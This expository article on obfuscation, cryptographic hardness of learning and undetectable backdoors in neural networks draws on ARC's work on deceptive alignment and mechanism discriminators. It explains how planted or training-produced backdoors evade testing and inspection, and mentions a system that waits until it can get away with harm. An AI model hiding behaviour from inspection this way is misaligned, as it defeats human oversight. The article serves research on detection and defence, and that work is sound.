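# Obfuscated circuits and hidden secrets in learned models: can a discriminator be learned as easily as the model it checks?

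## What it means to hide a secret in a model

A circuit is a fixed network of simple operations that computes an output from an input. A trained neural network is a circuit because its weights no longer change and it computes every output through the same sequence of multiplications, additions and thresholds. Anyone who has the network can run it, but understanding how it works is much harder. Cryptographers have developed ways to deliberately make programs harder to understand, which they call obfuscation. Researchers who study obfuscated circuits in machine learning ask whether a model can contain a working part that no inspector could find in a reasonable time. They also ask whether a discriminator, a procedure that recognises when such a part is responsible for an output, is harder to learn than the model itself.

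A small circuit C illustrates most of the problem. It reads a string x of 128 bits and outputs 1 if A(x) or B(x) holds. A(x) is a parity check that holds when an odd number of the first 100 bits are ones. B(x) holds when x equals one particular string s, which the designer picked at random among the strings that fail the parity check. C therefore outputs 1 on s only because of B, and it agrees with A on every other input. A mechanism is the reason, inside the computation, that a circuit gives a certain output on a certain input. C has two mechanisms for outputting 1, the parity check and the match with s.

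Nothing in C is hidden if the circuit is written without obfuscation. One block of gates computes the parity. Another compares x with s by flipping each bit of x where s has a zero, leaving the other bits alone, and outputting 1 if all 128 results are ones. A reader can work out s from which bits are flipped. The discriminator is just as easy to build, since it only has to compute A and B separately and check which one holds.

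Suppose the designer rewrites C so that it computes the same function without becoming too large, but no efficient reader can identify the two blocks. Shuffling the gates isn't enough, because a patient reader with good software could undo it. Cryptographers took from 2001 to 2021 to settle what a serious rewriting can and cannot hide, so for now we will assume such a rewriting is possible. The discriminator still exists, and anyone who kept the plain version of C can still run it. Theorists call that plain version advice, meaning extra information supplied to a procedure. A reader who has only the rewritten C has no efficient way to find the discriminator.

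### The working definitions

The simplest artificial neuron, the perceptron, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. With two inputs of weight 1, a threshold of 2 gives AND and a threshold of 1 gives OR. A single input of weight −1 with threshold 0 gives NOT. Any circuit of these gates therefore has a neural network of the same depth that computes the same function. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) includes a proof of this standard fact. This doesn't mean that training would find that network. Conversely, a network on a digital computer is already arithmetic on bits, so *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) treats a model as a function from n bits to a single 0 or 1. A longer output needs one such function per bit.

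An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps on inputs of length n stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Trying all 2ⁿ inputs takes longer than that. In this literature, "efficient" means polynomial time. A probability is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually drops below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p, as 2⁻ⁿ does. If an attack has a negligible chance of success, an efficient attacker who repeats it still has only a negligible chance, since they have time for only polynomially many attempts.

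A one-way function f is easy to compute and hard to invert. Given f(x) for a random x, no efficient algorithm finds an input that produces it, except with negligible probability. Nobody has proved that such functions exist. A proof would settle P versus NP, the question of whether a computer that can quickly check a solution can also quickly find one. Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) still described that question as open in late November. In October, OpenAI had refuted a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, with an algorithm that solves the logic problem 3-SAT in less than exponential time. That algorithm still needs more than polynomial time, according to the Czech news report *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* (Root.cz), so one-way functions may well exist.

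Some results on hidden secrets rest on narrower assumptions, often about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions where short vectors seem hard to find. These assumptions can weaken while the general one stands. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that beats earlier methods on some structured lattice problems, though only at enormous sizes. Running it would require a machine with more atoms than the observable universe contains, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) carries the company's full statement, which reports lower long-term confidence in structured lattices and higher confidence in unstructured ones. The best-known backdoor proofs use unstructured lattices, so if anything the news strengthens the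 case that those backdoors are hard to detect.

Two random sources of circuits are computationally indistinguishable if no polynomial-time procedure D, given a sample from one of them, can tell which source it came from with more than negligible advantage. In symbols, |Pr[D(P) = 1] − Pr[D(Q) = 1]| is negligible for every such D, where P and Q are samples from the two sources. Statistical undetectability is a stronger condition, under which the two distributions are so close that even unlimited computation gives little advantage. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) achieves it for one family of networks.

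How well a secret is hidden also depends on what the checker can see. With black-box access, a checker can only send inputs to the model and look at the outputs. With white-box access, it can read every weight, and in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) it can also see the training data. A white-box checker can do everything a black-box checker can, so a secret that survives white-box inspection is better hidden than one that survives only black-box inspection. Both terms describe the power of whoever inspects the model, not of whoever tampered with it.

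### Why testing does not find it

Suppose a tester knows exactly what A should output and wants to learn whether C ever departs from it. There are 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A billion machines, each trying a billion random inputs per second, would try about 3 × 10²⁵ in a year, which gives them roughly one chance in ten trillion of hitting s. If they had started at the Big Bang, the chance would now be about 1 in 800. The designer can always lengthen s, and each extra bit adds one comparison to the circuit and doubles the tester's work.

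Random testing finds common faults. If a model errs on 1% of inputs, 500 random tests will reveal at least one error more than 99% of the time. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a bank that buys a loan classifier and tries it on held-out applications. These tests give the bank a good estimate of the classifier's accuracy but almost no information about its behaviour on rare inputs, where a dishonest supplier would hide the tampering.

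The problem is worse if the bad behaviour depends on a cue that test inputs never contain. A speaker on AXRP (2023), an interview podcast on AI safety research, described a system that keeps checking whether it could get away with some harmful act. During training the answer is always no, so the system does not commit the act until the first situation in which the answer is yes. More test inputs from the same distribution would not help, because they would also lack the cue.

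If C is in its plain form, a tester with white-box access can read s off the gates without making any queries. Obfuscation is meant to prevent this.

### Four tasks that people confuse

"Finding the secret" can mean at least four things, and they differ a great deal in difficulty.

- Extraction: given C, produce s.
- Detection: given C and no particular input, decide whether it contains a B at all.
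- Run-time recognition: given C and an input x, decide whether the output on x comes from B.
- Removal: obtain the answers A would give, whether or not C contains a B.

A designer can use a one-way function f to make a secret easy to detect but hard to extract. The circuit C stores f(s) instead of s and compares it with f(x), much as a careful website stores passwords. A white-box reader can easily see that C has a second block and what it is for, but finding an input that triggers it is as hard as inverting f.

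Within extraction, Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, distinguishes finding a trigger from reconstructing the rule that triggers satisfy. A trigger is an input on which a tampered model departs from the original. C has only one, so anyone who finds it knows everything about B. In other models, every input that satisfies a certain rule is a trigger, and there are endlessly many of them. A defender who finds and blocks one has not reconstructed the rule, and the attacker can make another.

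Detecting a hidden secret can be infeasible even for someone who reads all the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this in 2022 for certain training methods, under cryptographic assumptions. Christiano and colleagues give that result as their reason for studying run-time recognition instead. A run-time checker has an advantage because the trigger is in the input when the attacker uses the secret, so the checker only has to judge one string instead of searching 2¹²⁸.

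Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, describe a way to remove a secret from a model without first detecting it. They compare this to washing one's hands, which gets rid of germs nobody has seen and does no harm if there were none. Their method builds on work from the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. The parity circuit illustrates the idea well.

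Suppose the buyer of C knows that the correct function is a parity of some of the bits, but not which bits. To get a trustworthy answer on x, the buyer picks a random 128-bit string r and flips the bits of x wherever r has a one, which gives x ⊕ r. Parity is linear, so A(x) = A(x ⊕ r) ⊕ A(r), where ⊕ between two single bits gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The buyer runs C on x ⊕ r and on r, then combines the two outputs with ⊕. Each of the two strings is uniformly random on its own, so the chance that either equals s is at most 2 in 2¹²⁸. The combined answer is therefore almost certainly A(x), even when x is s.

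The same two queries are enough for run-time recognition, because if the combined answer differs from C(x), then B produced the output. Goldwasser and colleagues call repairing a single answer local mitigation and obtaining an entire clean model global mitigation. The buyer of C can also achieve global mitigation by applying the two-query method to each of the 128 strings that contain a single 1. These 256 queries reveal which bits count, and the buyer can then write a new parity circuit and discard C. Even then, the buyer cannot tell whether C contained a B, because a clean copy of A does not help find the one input, out of 2¹²⁸, on which C might differ.

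All of this depends on the correct answer being a parity. The 2024 paper opens with the example of a tax authority that buys a model that is 90% accurate at spotting fraudulent returns. The supplier has secretly built in a list of people whose returns always pass. No similar identity lets the tax authority work out whether one return is honest from whether two random ones are. The paper's guarantees cover labels that are close to functions with a suitable structure, such as linear functions and polynomials. It is an open question whether real tasks have enough of that kind of structure.

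### Planted secrets and found ones

A secret s is planted when someone who knows it builds it into the model. The result is usually called a backdoor, a change that gives anyone who knows the secret special control over the model's behaviour and leaves ordinary behaviour almost untouched. The person who plants it need not be hostile. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that a hidden pattern known only to the trainer could prove who trained a model. They also describe the constructions that rely on full-strength obfuscation as far from practical, so the strongest planted secrets remain theoretical for now.

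How a secret enters a model limits what the secret can be. Kaneko proved that if a secret rule reaches the model only through the labels on training examples, then the training procedure is an algorithm for learning the rule. A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and get a working copy. An attacker therefore cannot use labels to hide a rule that is too hard to learn. The proof does not cover an attacker who writes the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers used in training. It also does not cover one whose triggers the defender has never seen, because it assumes the defender has labelled examples without showing how to get them.

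A found secret is one that training produces without anyone planting it. Training adjusts a model's weights until the errors are small, and the resulting circuit may happen to work by two mechanisms that nobody designed and nobody can see. Nobody has an unobfuscated version of that circuit. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of keeping AI systems to their makers' intentions, takes this case seriously in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a system behaves well in training in order to get the chance to behave otherwise later. To the user, such a system looks like a backdoored one, except that ordinary training produced it, so the analogy treats training as the attacker.

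ARC considers it rather unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as a cryptographic obfuscation. It finds a looser form of obfuscation much more plausible, since most trained networks are already largely unreadable without anyone trying to make them so. The defender also has the record of the whole training run, which the buyer of a model with a planted backdoor usually lacks. That record might serve the same purpose as the secret key to a planted backdoor.

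### Why the question matters to the people who ask it

A check on a model is of little use if someone can make what it looks for unreadable. Cryptographers see this mainly as a problem of trust between buyers and suppliers. Goldwasser and colleagues concluded in 2022 that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must accept the risk of a backdoor, because no inspection can rule one out.

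ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault, some cameras, and a model that predicts very well what the cameras will show. Let x be a plan of action, and let C(x) = 1 mean that the model predicts a picture of the diamond in its place. This can happen because the plan keeps the diamond safe, which is case A(x), or because somebody tampers with the cameras, which is case B(x). The prediction is the same in both cases, so people who choose plans by their predicted pictures may choose one that involves tampering, particularly if tampering is easier than guarding the diamond. A discriminator that distinguishes the two cases would let them reject those plans.

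A discriminator exists for the obfuscated parity circuit, but it is hard to find. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers a worse case, in which no efficient discriminator exists. Interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, would then be no help, because however well people understood the model, they would have no feasible way to tell a safe diamond from a doctored picture. ARC hoped and conjectured that this never happens and that the discriminator can always be learned along with the model.

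## 1984 to 1994: functions that are easy to run and hard to learn

The parity check A from the first section is easy to learn from examples. Each random input and its correct output give one linear equation about which of the 128 bits count. After 150 random examples, the chance that the equations fail to determine those bits is below one in four million. In the 1980s computer scientists began to ask which other circuits an algorithm could learn from examples, and they found in cryptography the first good reasons to think that many could not be learned.

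### Learning from examples

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, counted a program as learned if a machine acquired it by any means other than explicit programming. In the original definition, the learning algorithm could draw random inputs on which the unknown function outputs 1, and could query an oracle about inputs it chose. It had to return a program that never output 1 wrongly and rarely output 0 when the function outputs 1. Later researchers allowed both kinds of error and named the result probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

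An algorithm PAC learns a class of functions if it succeeds for every function c in the class, every probability distribution over the inputs, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1. It receives random inputs x labelled with c(x). With probability at least 1 − δ, it must return a hypothesis h that disagrees with c on a new input from the same distribution with probability at most ε. Its running time must be polynomial in the input length n, 1/ε and 1/δ. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant allow h to take any form that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. A proof that a class is hard to learn in this sense therefore applies to algorithms that return any such hypothesis, including a neural network.

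PAC learning doesn't require finding a secret input that rarely occurs. If the inputs are uniformly random, an algorithm given examples of the circuit C can return the parity check A and ignore the secret string s. Its error is then 1 in 2¹²⁸, which is below any realistic ε. If s came up often in the examples, the algorithm would have to account for it, but the examples would then reveal s. So a model can be easy to learn while its backdoor stays hidden. Christiano and colleagues later had to work out separately how learnability affects defence against backdoors.

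In 1984, Valiant gave learning algorithms for a few classes of logical expressions, but doubted that one could exist for all polynomial-size circuits. Suppose an encryption scheme is secure even against an attacker who can have messages of their choice encrypted. The attacker can get as many examples of the encryption function as they want and still cannot approximate it, so the function is not learnable. Valiant called this circumstantial evidence, but a more solid construction was already circulating.

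### Pseudorandom functions

A random function from k bits to k bits is just a table of 2ᵏ random entries, so writing it down takes k·2ᵏ bits. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1983), in *How to Construct Random Functions*, showed how to imitate such a table with a seed of only k bits. They started from a pseudorandom generator G, an algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no polynomial-time test can tell from coin flips. Let G turn k bits into 2k bits, and write G₀(x) for the first half of its output on x and G₁(x) for the second half. The seed x then defines a function fₓ through a binary tree:

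1. Put x at the root.
2. Run G on the string at each node, and write the first half of the output in the left child and the second half in the right child.
3. Continue for k levels.
4. To find fₓ(y), start at the root and read the bits of y as directions, left for 0 and right for 1. The string in the leaf at the end of the path is fₓ(y).

For example, when k = 2, fₓ(10) = G₀(G₁(x)). When k = 128, the tree has 2¹²⁸ leaves, but computing any one takes only 128 runs of G. A variant of this tree, the punctured pseudorandom function, later became a standard tool in obfuscation research.

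The proof that fₓ looks random goes down the tree one level at a time. Suppose some efficient test T, which may query the function at any inputs it chooses, can tell fₓ from a truly random function with advantage 1/Q(k) for some polynomial Q. Define k + 1 versions of the tree, where version i has independent random strings at level i and uses G to compute everything below them. Version 0 is the real construction and version k is a truly random function, so T's acceptance probability must change by at least 1/(k·Q(k)) between some version i and the next. These two versions differ only in whether the strings at level i + 1 come from G or are chosen at random. T would therefore give an efficient test for telling the output of G from random bits, and by assumption there is none. The test is efficient because T makes only polynomially many queries, and only the parts of the tree needed to answer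 them have to be computed.

It follows that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these functions from examples. Take the first bit of fₓ(y) as the label of y, and suppose such an algorithm reached 60% accuracy on new inputs after seeing polynomially many examples. On a truly random function it would get 50%, because the labels of unseen inputs are independent random bits. We could then distinguish fₓ from a random function by measuring the algorithm's accuracy, which the proof rules out. Letting the algorithm choose its examples doesn't help. Goldreich and colleagues describe a learner that queries the function freely, picks a new input to be tested on, and then receives either the function's true value there or a random string. No polynomial-time learner can tell which it received with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

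The 1983 version assumed one-way functions that never send two different inputs to the same output. A later version by Goldreich and colleagues assumed only that some one-way function exists, so the result now depends on about the weakest assumption in cryptography. The unlearnable function is also small, and anyone who has the seed can compute it quickly.

### Small formulas are hard too

Pseudorandom functions show that polynomial-size circuits as a whole are not learnable, but learning theorists were mostly interested in simpler classes, such as Boolean formulas, which are built from AND, OR and NOT and never reuse an intermediate result. In work first presented in 1989, Kearns and Valiant looked for the simplest functions that cryptography makes hard to learn, and found them in public-key encryption.

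In such a scheme, Alice publishes a function that anyone can use to encrypt messages to her, and keeps a private key for decrypting them. An eavesdropper can encrypt as many messages as she likes. Each one gives her an example of the decryption function, with the encrypted message as the input and the original as the output. If decryption were learnable from examples, she could learn to read Alice's messages. Yet a small circuit can compute the decryption function if it has Alice's private key built in.

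In the RSA cryptosystem, Alice multiplies two large primes p and q to get N, then publishes N and an exponent e. A message x becomes r = xᵉ mod N, the remainder when xᵉ is divided by N. Alice's private key is an exponent d for which rᵈ mod N gives back x. Kearns and Valiant define a learning problem in which the label is the last bit of x and the input is N, e and the successive squares r, r², r⁴, r⁸ and so on, all modulo N. Anyone can produce such examples without the key by choosing x first. By an earlier theorem, guessing the last bit of x even slightly better than chance is enough to recover all of x. So an efficient learner that did slightly better than chance would break RSA.

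The squares make the function simple to compute. Computing rᵈ from r alone takes a long chain of multiplications. With the squares supplied, Alice only has to multiply together the powers of r whose exponents add up to d. Take p = 5, q = 11, e = 3 and d = 27. The message x = 8 encrypts to r = 17, and the squares that follow are 14, 31, 26 and 16. Since 27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16, Alice computes 17 × 14 × 26 × 16 mod 55 and gets 8, whose last bit is 0. A circuit can compute such a product in a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of n, and any circuit that shallow unfolds into a formula of polynomial size. Giving away the squares doesn't weaken security, because an eavesdropper could compute them from r herself.

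Kearns and Valiant proved the same for small finite automata and for threshold circuits of constant depth, which they describe as a simplified form of neural network. So if RSA is secure, a network with a fixed number of layers can compute functions that no efficient training method could learn from examples. This result doesn't cover quantum computers, since a large enough one could factor N with Shor's algorithm. The theorem concerns the hardest functions in each class, on inputs chosen to be hard, so it doesn't show that the functions people train networks on are hard to learn.

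The reduction doesn't cover learners that can query inputs of their choice, because answering those queries would require decrypting messages without the key. Angluin and Michael Kharitonov closed this gap in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* by using an encryption scheme that stays secure even against attackers who can get encrypted messages of their choice decrypted, so black-box access does not make formulas learnable either.

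### Producing samples and judging them

In all of these problems, the learner has to predict labels. A generative model instead has to produce new samples that resemble the old ones, and a learner can do that without being able to judge a sample. Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994) made this difference precise in *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions*. Let D be a probability distribution over strings of n bits.

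- A generator for D is a polynomial-size circuit that takes truly random bits and outputs a string y distributed according to D.
- An evaluator for D is a polynomial-size circuit that takes a string y and outputs D[y], the probability of y under D.

A learner sees independent samples from an unknown distribution D in some class. To learn with a generator, it must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a generator whose distribution D′ is within ε of D, in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ. Learning with an evaluator is defined the same way, except that the learner returns an evaluator. The measure of error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ D[y] log(D[y]/D′[y]), which is the average number of extra bits needed to encode a sample from D with a code designed for D′.

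Their separating example hides the result of a biased coin flip in a number. It uses N = pq for two secret primes, a bias r, and a number z that is not a square modulo N. Each sample starts with a random x that has no factor in common with N. The output is N together with x² mod N with probability r, and N together with zx² mod N otherwise. Telling squares from non-squares modulo N is easy with the primes, but cryptographers believe it is infeasible without them for a suitable choice of z.

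A learner can still generate new samples by storing the ones it has seen, picking one at random and multiplying it by a fresh random square. A square times a square is a square, and a non-square times a square is a non-square. Modulo 21, for instance, the squares that share no factor with 21 are 1, 4 and 16. Multiplying the non-square 5 by each of them gives 5, 20 and 17, none of which is a square. The new samples therefore keep the proportion of squares in the stored ones, which is close to r if the learner stored enough. The learner does this without identifying which samples are squares. An accurate evaluator would have to identify them, because it must give squares and non-squares different probabilities when the coin is biased. Kearns and colleagues therefore conclude that this class is learnable with a generator but not with an evaluator, assuming that squares are hard to recognise.

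A small evaluator with p and q built in does exist here, but the learner cannot find it. The same paper also describes a case where a small evaluator probably doesn't exist. If each output bit is the OR of at most three random input bits, a learner can reconstruct the whole circuit from samples, except for the names of the inputs. But computing the probability of a given output can be as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, which is thought to be harder than finding one. ARC's question about discriminators has the same two cases: a small discriminator may exist that the learner cannot find, or none may exist.

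If one-way functions exist, some distributions are hard to learn in either sense. One example is the distribution of pairs (y, fₓ(y)), where y is random and fₓ is a pseudorandom function with a hidden seed x. To produce correct new pairs, a generator would have to predict the function.

### A generator that fools every small discriminator

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) later made a discriminator part of training. One neural network generates samples while another, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real data, and each improves against the other. The hope is that once no discriminator can distinguish the samples from real data, the generator has learned the real distribution. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) showed in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, a generator can meet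 this standard without learning the distribution, even with perfect training and unlimited data.

They measure distance with the Wasserstein metric, which is already defined in terms of discriminators:

W₁(P, Q) = the largest value of E_P[f] − E_Q[f] over all 1-Lipschitz functions f.

Here E_P[f] is the average of f over samples from P, and 1-Lipschitz means that f never changes by more than the distance its input moves. The metric puts no limit on how hard f is to compute. Real discriminators are limited, and Chen and colleagues take them to be neural networks of polynomial size and depth whose output changes at most polynomially fast.

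The simplest case uses a pseudorandom generator that stretches m random bits to d bits, where d is polynomially larger than m (for example, d = m²). The target is the uniform distribution over all 2ᵈ strings, of which the generator can produce at most 2ᵐ, a vanishing fraction. Let f(y) be the distance from y to the nearest string the generator can produce. This function is 1-Lipschitz, equals zero on every generated string and is at least some positive constant on nearly all the others, so the generator's distribution is far from uniform. But evaluating f seems to require searching all 2ᵐ outputs. If a polynomial-size network could tell the two distributions apart, comparing its output with a suitable threshold would give a polynomial-size circuit that breaks the generator.

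Chen and colleagues assume a local pseudorandom generator, in which each output bit depends on a fixed number of input bits, however long the seed. A network of constant size can therefore compute each output bit. An ordinary pseudorandom generator would give a weaker result, because the network that computes it might be so sensitive to small changes in its input that it would be a more powerful kind of network than the discriminators it fools. The paper also extends the result to Gaussian seeds and to continuous targets that a simple network can produce, provided the target is not concentrated around a few points. Collections of realistic images should meet that condition.

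As an illustration, Chen and colleagues built a generator that stretches 50 bits to 200. Each output bit depends on five randomly chosen input bits and is the parity of three of them together with the AND of the other two. They trained discriminators with one to four hidden layers, and none did better than guessing, although the generator can produce at most about one in 10⁴⁵ of the possible strings. This is little evidence that a generator of that size is secure, since a program that checked a billion seeds per second would get through all of them in about two weeks, and they note that their training may have missed the best discriminator. The general result rests on the assumption about local generators, and in support of it they cite several broad families of attack that provably fail. Doing without any such assumption would be very hard. They show that an unconditional proof of even a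 much weaker version, with discriminators of constant depth and barely more than linear size, would settle long-standing open problems about circuits.

They also doubt that ordinary GAN training would find such a generator, though whether training produces circuits of this kind is a separate question. They suggest that closeness in the Wasserstein metric may be too strict a requirement, because generated samples that no efficient procedure can tell from real ones will serve for any efficient use. That is a reasonable answer for someone who only wants good samples, but not for someone who needs to know where a particular sample came from.

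### What a reader of the weights would add

The 2022 theorem covers every discriminator of polynomial size, including one whose designer has studied the generator's circuit. The discriminator sees only samples. If it also received the seed used to produce a sample, it could run the generator on that seed and compare the results. The learners studied by Kearns and Valiant and by Angluin are more restricted. Kearns and Valiant's see only examples, and Angluin's can also make queries but get no other information.

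An inspector with white-box access to a trained network can read the weights and watch each input pass through them. For most of the constructions above, that is enough to expose the secret. The seed of a pseudorandom function sits at the root of its tree, so anyone who reads it off the circuit can compute every value. The RSA decryption circuit contains d, and anyone who watches the original hidden-coin circuit run can see how the coin falls. But under the assumptions above, even someone who knows the wiring of the OR circuits or the local pseudorandom generator has no efficient way to compute the probability of every output. For the generator, such a method would distinguish its samples from uniformly random strings, because the generator gives nearly all of those strings probability zero. In both cases, the difficulty is in accounting for all possible inputs, since an inspector can follow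 any single one. To hide a key from an inspector, a designer would need to build a circuit that uses the key without revealing it.

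## 2001 to 2021: what obfuscation can and cannot hide

Programmers have tried for decades to write programs that use a secret without revealing it. Their obfuscation tools rename variables, shuffle instructions and disguise how a program uses memory. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues point out in *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing* that such tools have no formal guarantee and that attackers have eventually broken them all. A 2021 contest for homemade obfuscation methods drew 97 entries, and attackers broke every one before it ended. Starting in 2001, cryptographers instead defined what a perfect obfuscator would have to do, proved that none exists, and spent the next twenty years working on a weaker definition.

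### The virtual black box

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first presented in 2001) defines an obfuscator as a randomised algorithm O that turns a circuit C into another circuit O(C) and meets three conditions.

- Functionality: O(C) computes the same function as C.
- Polynomial slowdown: the size of O(C) is at most p(|C|), where |C| is the size of C and p is a fixed polynomial.
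- Virtual black box: for every polynomial-time reader R that outputs a single bit, there is a polynomial-time simulator S that has only black-box access to C, and |Pr[R(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S = 1]| is negligible for every C.

The third condition means that reading the obfuscated code is no more useful than running it. The parity circuit from the first section also outputs 1 on one secret string s. A tester with black-box access has almost no chance of finding s, so if the condition held, a reader of the obfuscated circuit would have almost no chance either.

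Barak and colleagues chose the weakest version of the definition, in which R outputs only one bit, so that ruling it out would mean as much as possible. Allowing longer outputs would make the definition impossible to meet for a trivial reason. R could copy out O(C), and no simulator could match that when C computes a pseudorandom function, because nobody can write a working program for such a function from queries alone.

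Much of cryptography would have followed from such an obfuscator. In the 1970s Diffie and Hellman had suggested making a public encryption key by scrambling a program that encrypts with a private key. An obfuscated program could also decrypt two messages, combine them and encrypt the result, so someone running it could compute on the data without seeing it.

### Two programs that no obfuscator can hide

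The impossibility proof uses two short programs that share a pair of random k-bit strings, α and β.

- P(x) returns β if x = α, and a string of k zeros otherwise.
- T(Q) takes a program Q as its input, runs Q on α, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

Let Z be a program that returns k zeros on every input. Suppose a reader receives an obfuscated copy of T and an obfuscated program that is either P or Z, and has to work out which it is. The reader can run the obfuscated T on the other program. The answer is always 1 for P, but for Z it is 1 only when β is all zeros, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ.

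Someone with only black-box access cannot do this. To notice a difference between P and Z, they would have to query the first program on α, or write a program that returns β on α and submit it to T. Each attempt succeeds with probability about 2⁻ᵏ, so polynomially many attempts almost certainly fail. No simulator can therefore match the reader, and the obfuscator fails however well it scrambles the code. The reader succeeds without understanding either program, because a program's code is a short object that one can feed to another program, whereas a black box only returns outputs.

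The definition concerns one program at a time, so Barak and colleagues combine P and T into a single program, with an added input bit that selects which of them runs. This is enough for programs that accept inputs of any length. Circuits are harder because they have a fixed input length, and the obfuscated P may be too long to fit into T. Barak and colleagues therefore replace T with a circuit that performs three operations using a hidden key. It outputs the bits of α in encrypted form. Given two encrypted bits and a logical operation, it returns the encrypted result. Given k encrypted bits, it decrypts them and returns α if they equal β. Someone who has the code of P can evaluate it on the encrypted α one gate at a time, submit the encrypted output and receive α, while someone without the code sees only encryptions.

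That encryption requires a one-way function, which an efficient virtual black-box obfuscator would provide. The proof therefore rules out such obfuscators without any unproved assumption.

The result is considerably stronger if one-way functions exist. For some circuits, a reader can then reconstruct the full original source from any program that computes the same function, but an efficient tester with only black-box access cannot tell one particular bit of that source from a coin flip. Even an obfuscator with unlimited running time cannot protect these circuits. Under standard assumptions such as the hardness of factoring, some of them are constant-depth threshold circuits, which Kearns and Valiant described as a simplified form of neural network. So restricting an obfuscator to shallow networks does not avoid the problem.

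The theorem shows that no single method can hide every circuit, but it does not show that any useful circuit is impossible to hide. As Barak and colleagues acknowledge, the circuits in its proof are contrived. The theorem also does not rule out weaker definitions of obfuscation, and their paper proposes one that became the standard.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

An indistinguishability obfuscator (iO) satisfies the first two conditions above and replaces the third. For every polynomial-time algorithm R there must be a negligible function μ such that, for any two circuits C₁ and C₂ of the same size k that compute the same function,

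|Pr[R(O(C₁)) = 1] − Pr[R(O(C₂)) = 1]| ≤ μ(k).

For example, a circuit can compute the exclusive or of two bits as (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y), or as (x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x). The first uses four gates and the second five, so a designer would add an idle gate to the first to match their sizes. After obfuscation, no efficient reader can tell which version the designer started from. The reader can still tell that the circuit computes an exclusive or by running it on all four possible inputs.

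The proof that used P and T does not rule out the new definition, which only compares circuits that compute the same function. The reader in that proof distinguished P from Z, which compute different functions.

An obfuscator of this kind is easy to build with unlimited time, but difficult to build if it must run in polynomial time. With unlimited time, it can search through all circuits of the same size as C in alphabetical order and output the first one that computes the same function. It then outputs the same circuit for any two equivalent circuits of equal size, so you can't tell from the output which one it was given.

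### Why iO is the best possible obfuscation

*On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) defines an obfuscator O as best possible if its output reveals no more than any other circuit of the same size that computes the same function. Formally, for every efficient learner L there must be an efficient simulator S such that L(O(C₁)) and S(C₂) are computationally indistinguishable whenever C₁ and C₂ have the same size and compute the same function.

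They proved that every efficient iO has this property. Let S obfuscate C₂ and run L on the result, so that S(C₂) = L(O(C₂)). By the definition of iO, no efficient test can distinguish O(C₁) from O(C₂). So no efficient test can distinguish L(O(C₁)) from L(O(C₂)) either, because running L and then that test would be an efficient way to distinguish the obfuscated circuits. O must be efficient, since otherwise S would not be.

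Obfuscators invented later cannot hide more than iO either. The lecture notes *Program Obfuscation II* suppose that someone discovers a superior obfuscator O′. If we add idle gates to a circuit C until it is as large as O′(C) and then apply iO, the result is indistinguishable from iO applied to O′(C). Anyone who has O′(C) could apply iO to it themselves, so iO on the enlarged circuit hides whatever O′ hides. The designer needs to know how much larger O′ makes circuits, but not how it works.

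Obfuscation can keep s from being extracted from the parity circuit C, even though s is written openly in C's gates. Let f be a one-way function that permutes the 128-bit strings, and let C′ output 1 if the parity check holds or f(x) = f(s). C′ computes the same function as C but contains f(s) instead of s. Once C is padded to the same size as C′, the obfuscations of the two circuits are indistinguishable, so an efficient reader that could find s in the obfuscation of C could also find it in the obfuscation of C′. But anyone who knows f(s) can build and obfuscate C′, so such a reader could be used to invert f, which no efficient algorithm can do.

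This argument worked because there was a circuit C′ that hides s. The guarantee of iO is always relative to the other circuits for the same function. If all of them reveal the secret, the obfuscated circuit does too, even though it is the best possible obfuscation. Goldwasser and Rothblum illustrate this with ordered decision diagrams, flowcharts that read the input bits in a fixed order and branch on each. Every function has a single smallest diagram, and when the diagrams are of polynomial size, an efficient algorithm finds it. If the obfuscated program must also be a diagram, the best possible obfuscator outputs the smallest one. For a program that accepts only the string p, the smallest diagram checks the input against p bit by bit, so anyone who reads the diagram can recover p.

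They also showed that if P = NP, a perfect iO exists for all polynomial-size circuits, because the smallest equivalent circuit can be found efficiently. In that case, anyone could also find s efficiently by solving for an input on which C and the parity check disagree. So the existence of iO alone does not guarantee that anything stays secret. It has to be combined with a hard problem, usually a one-way function. Even then, each secret needs its own proof that some equivalent circuit hides it.

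### Puncturing

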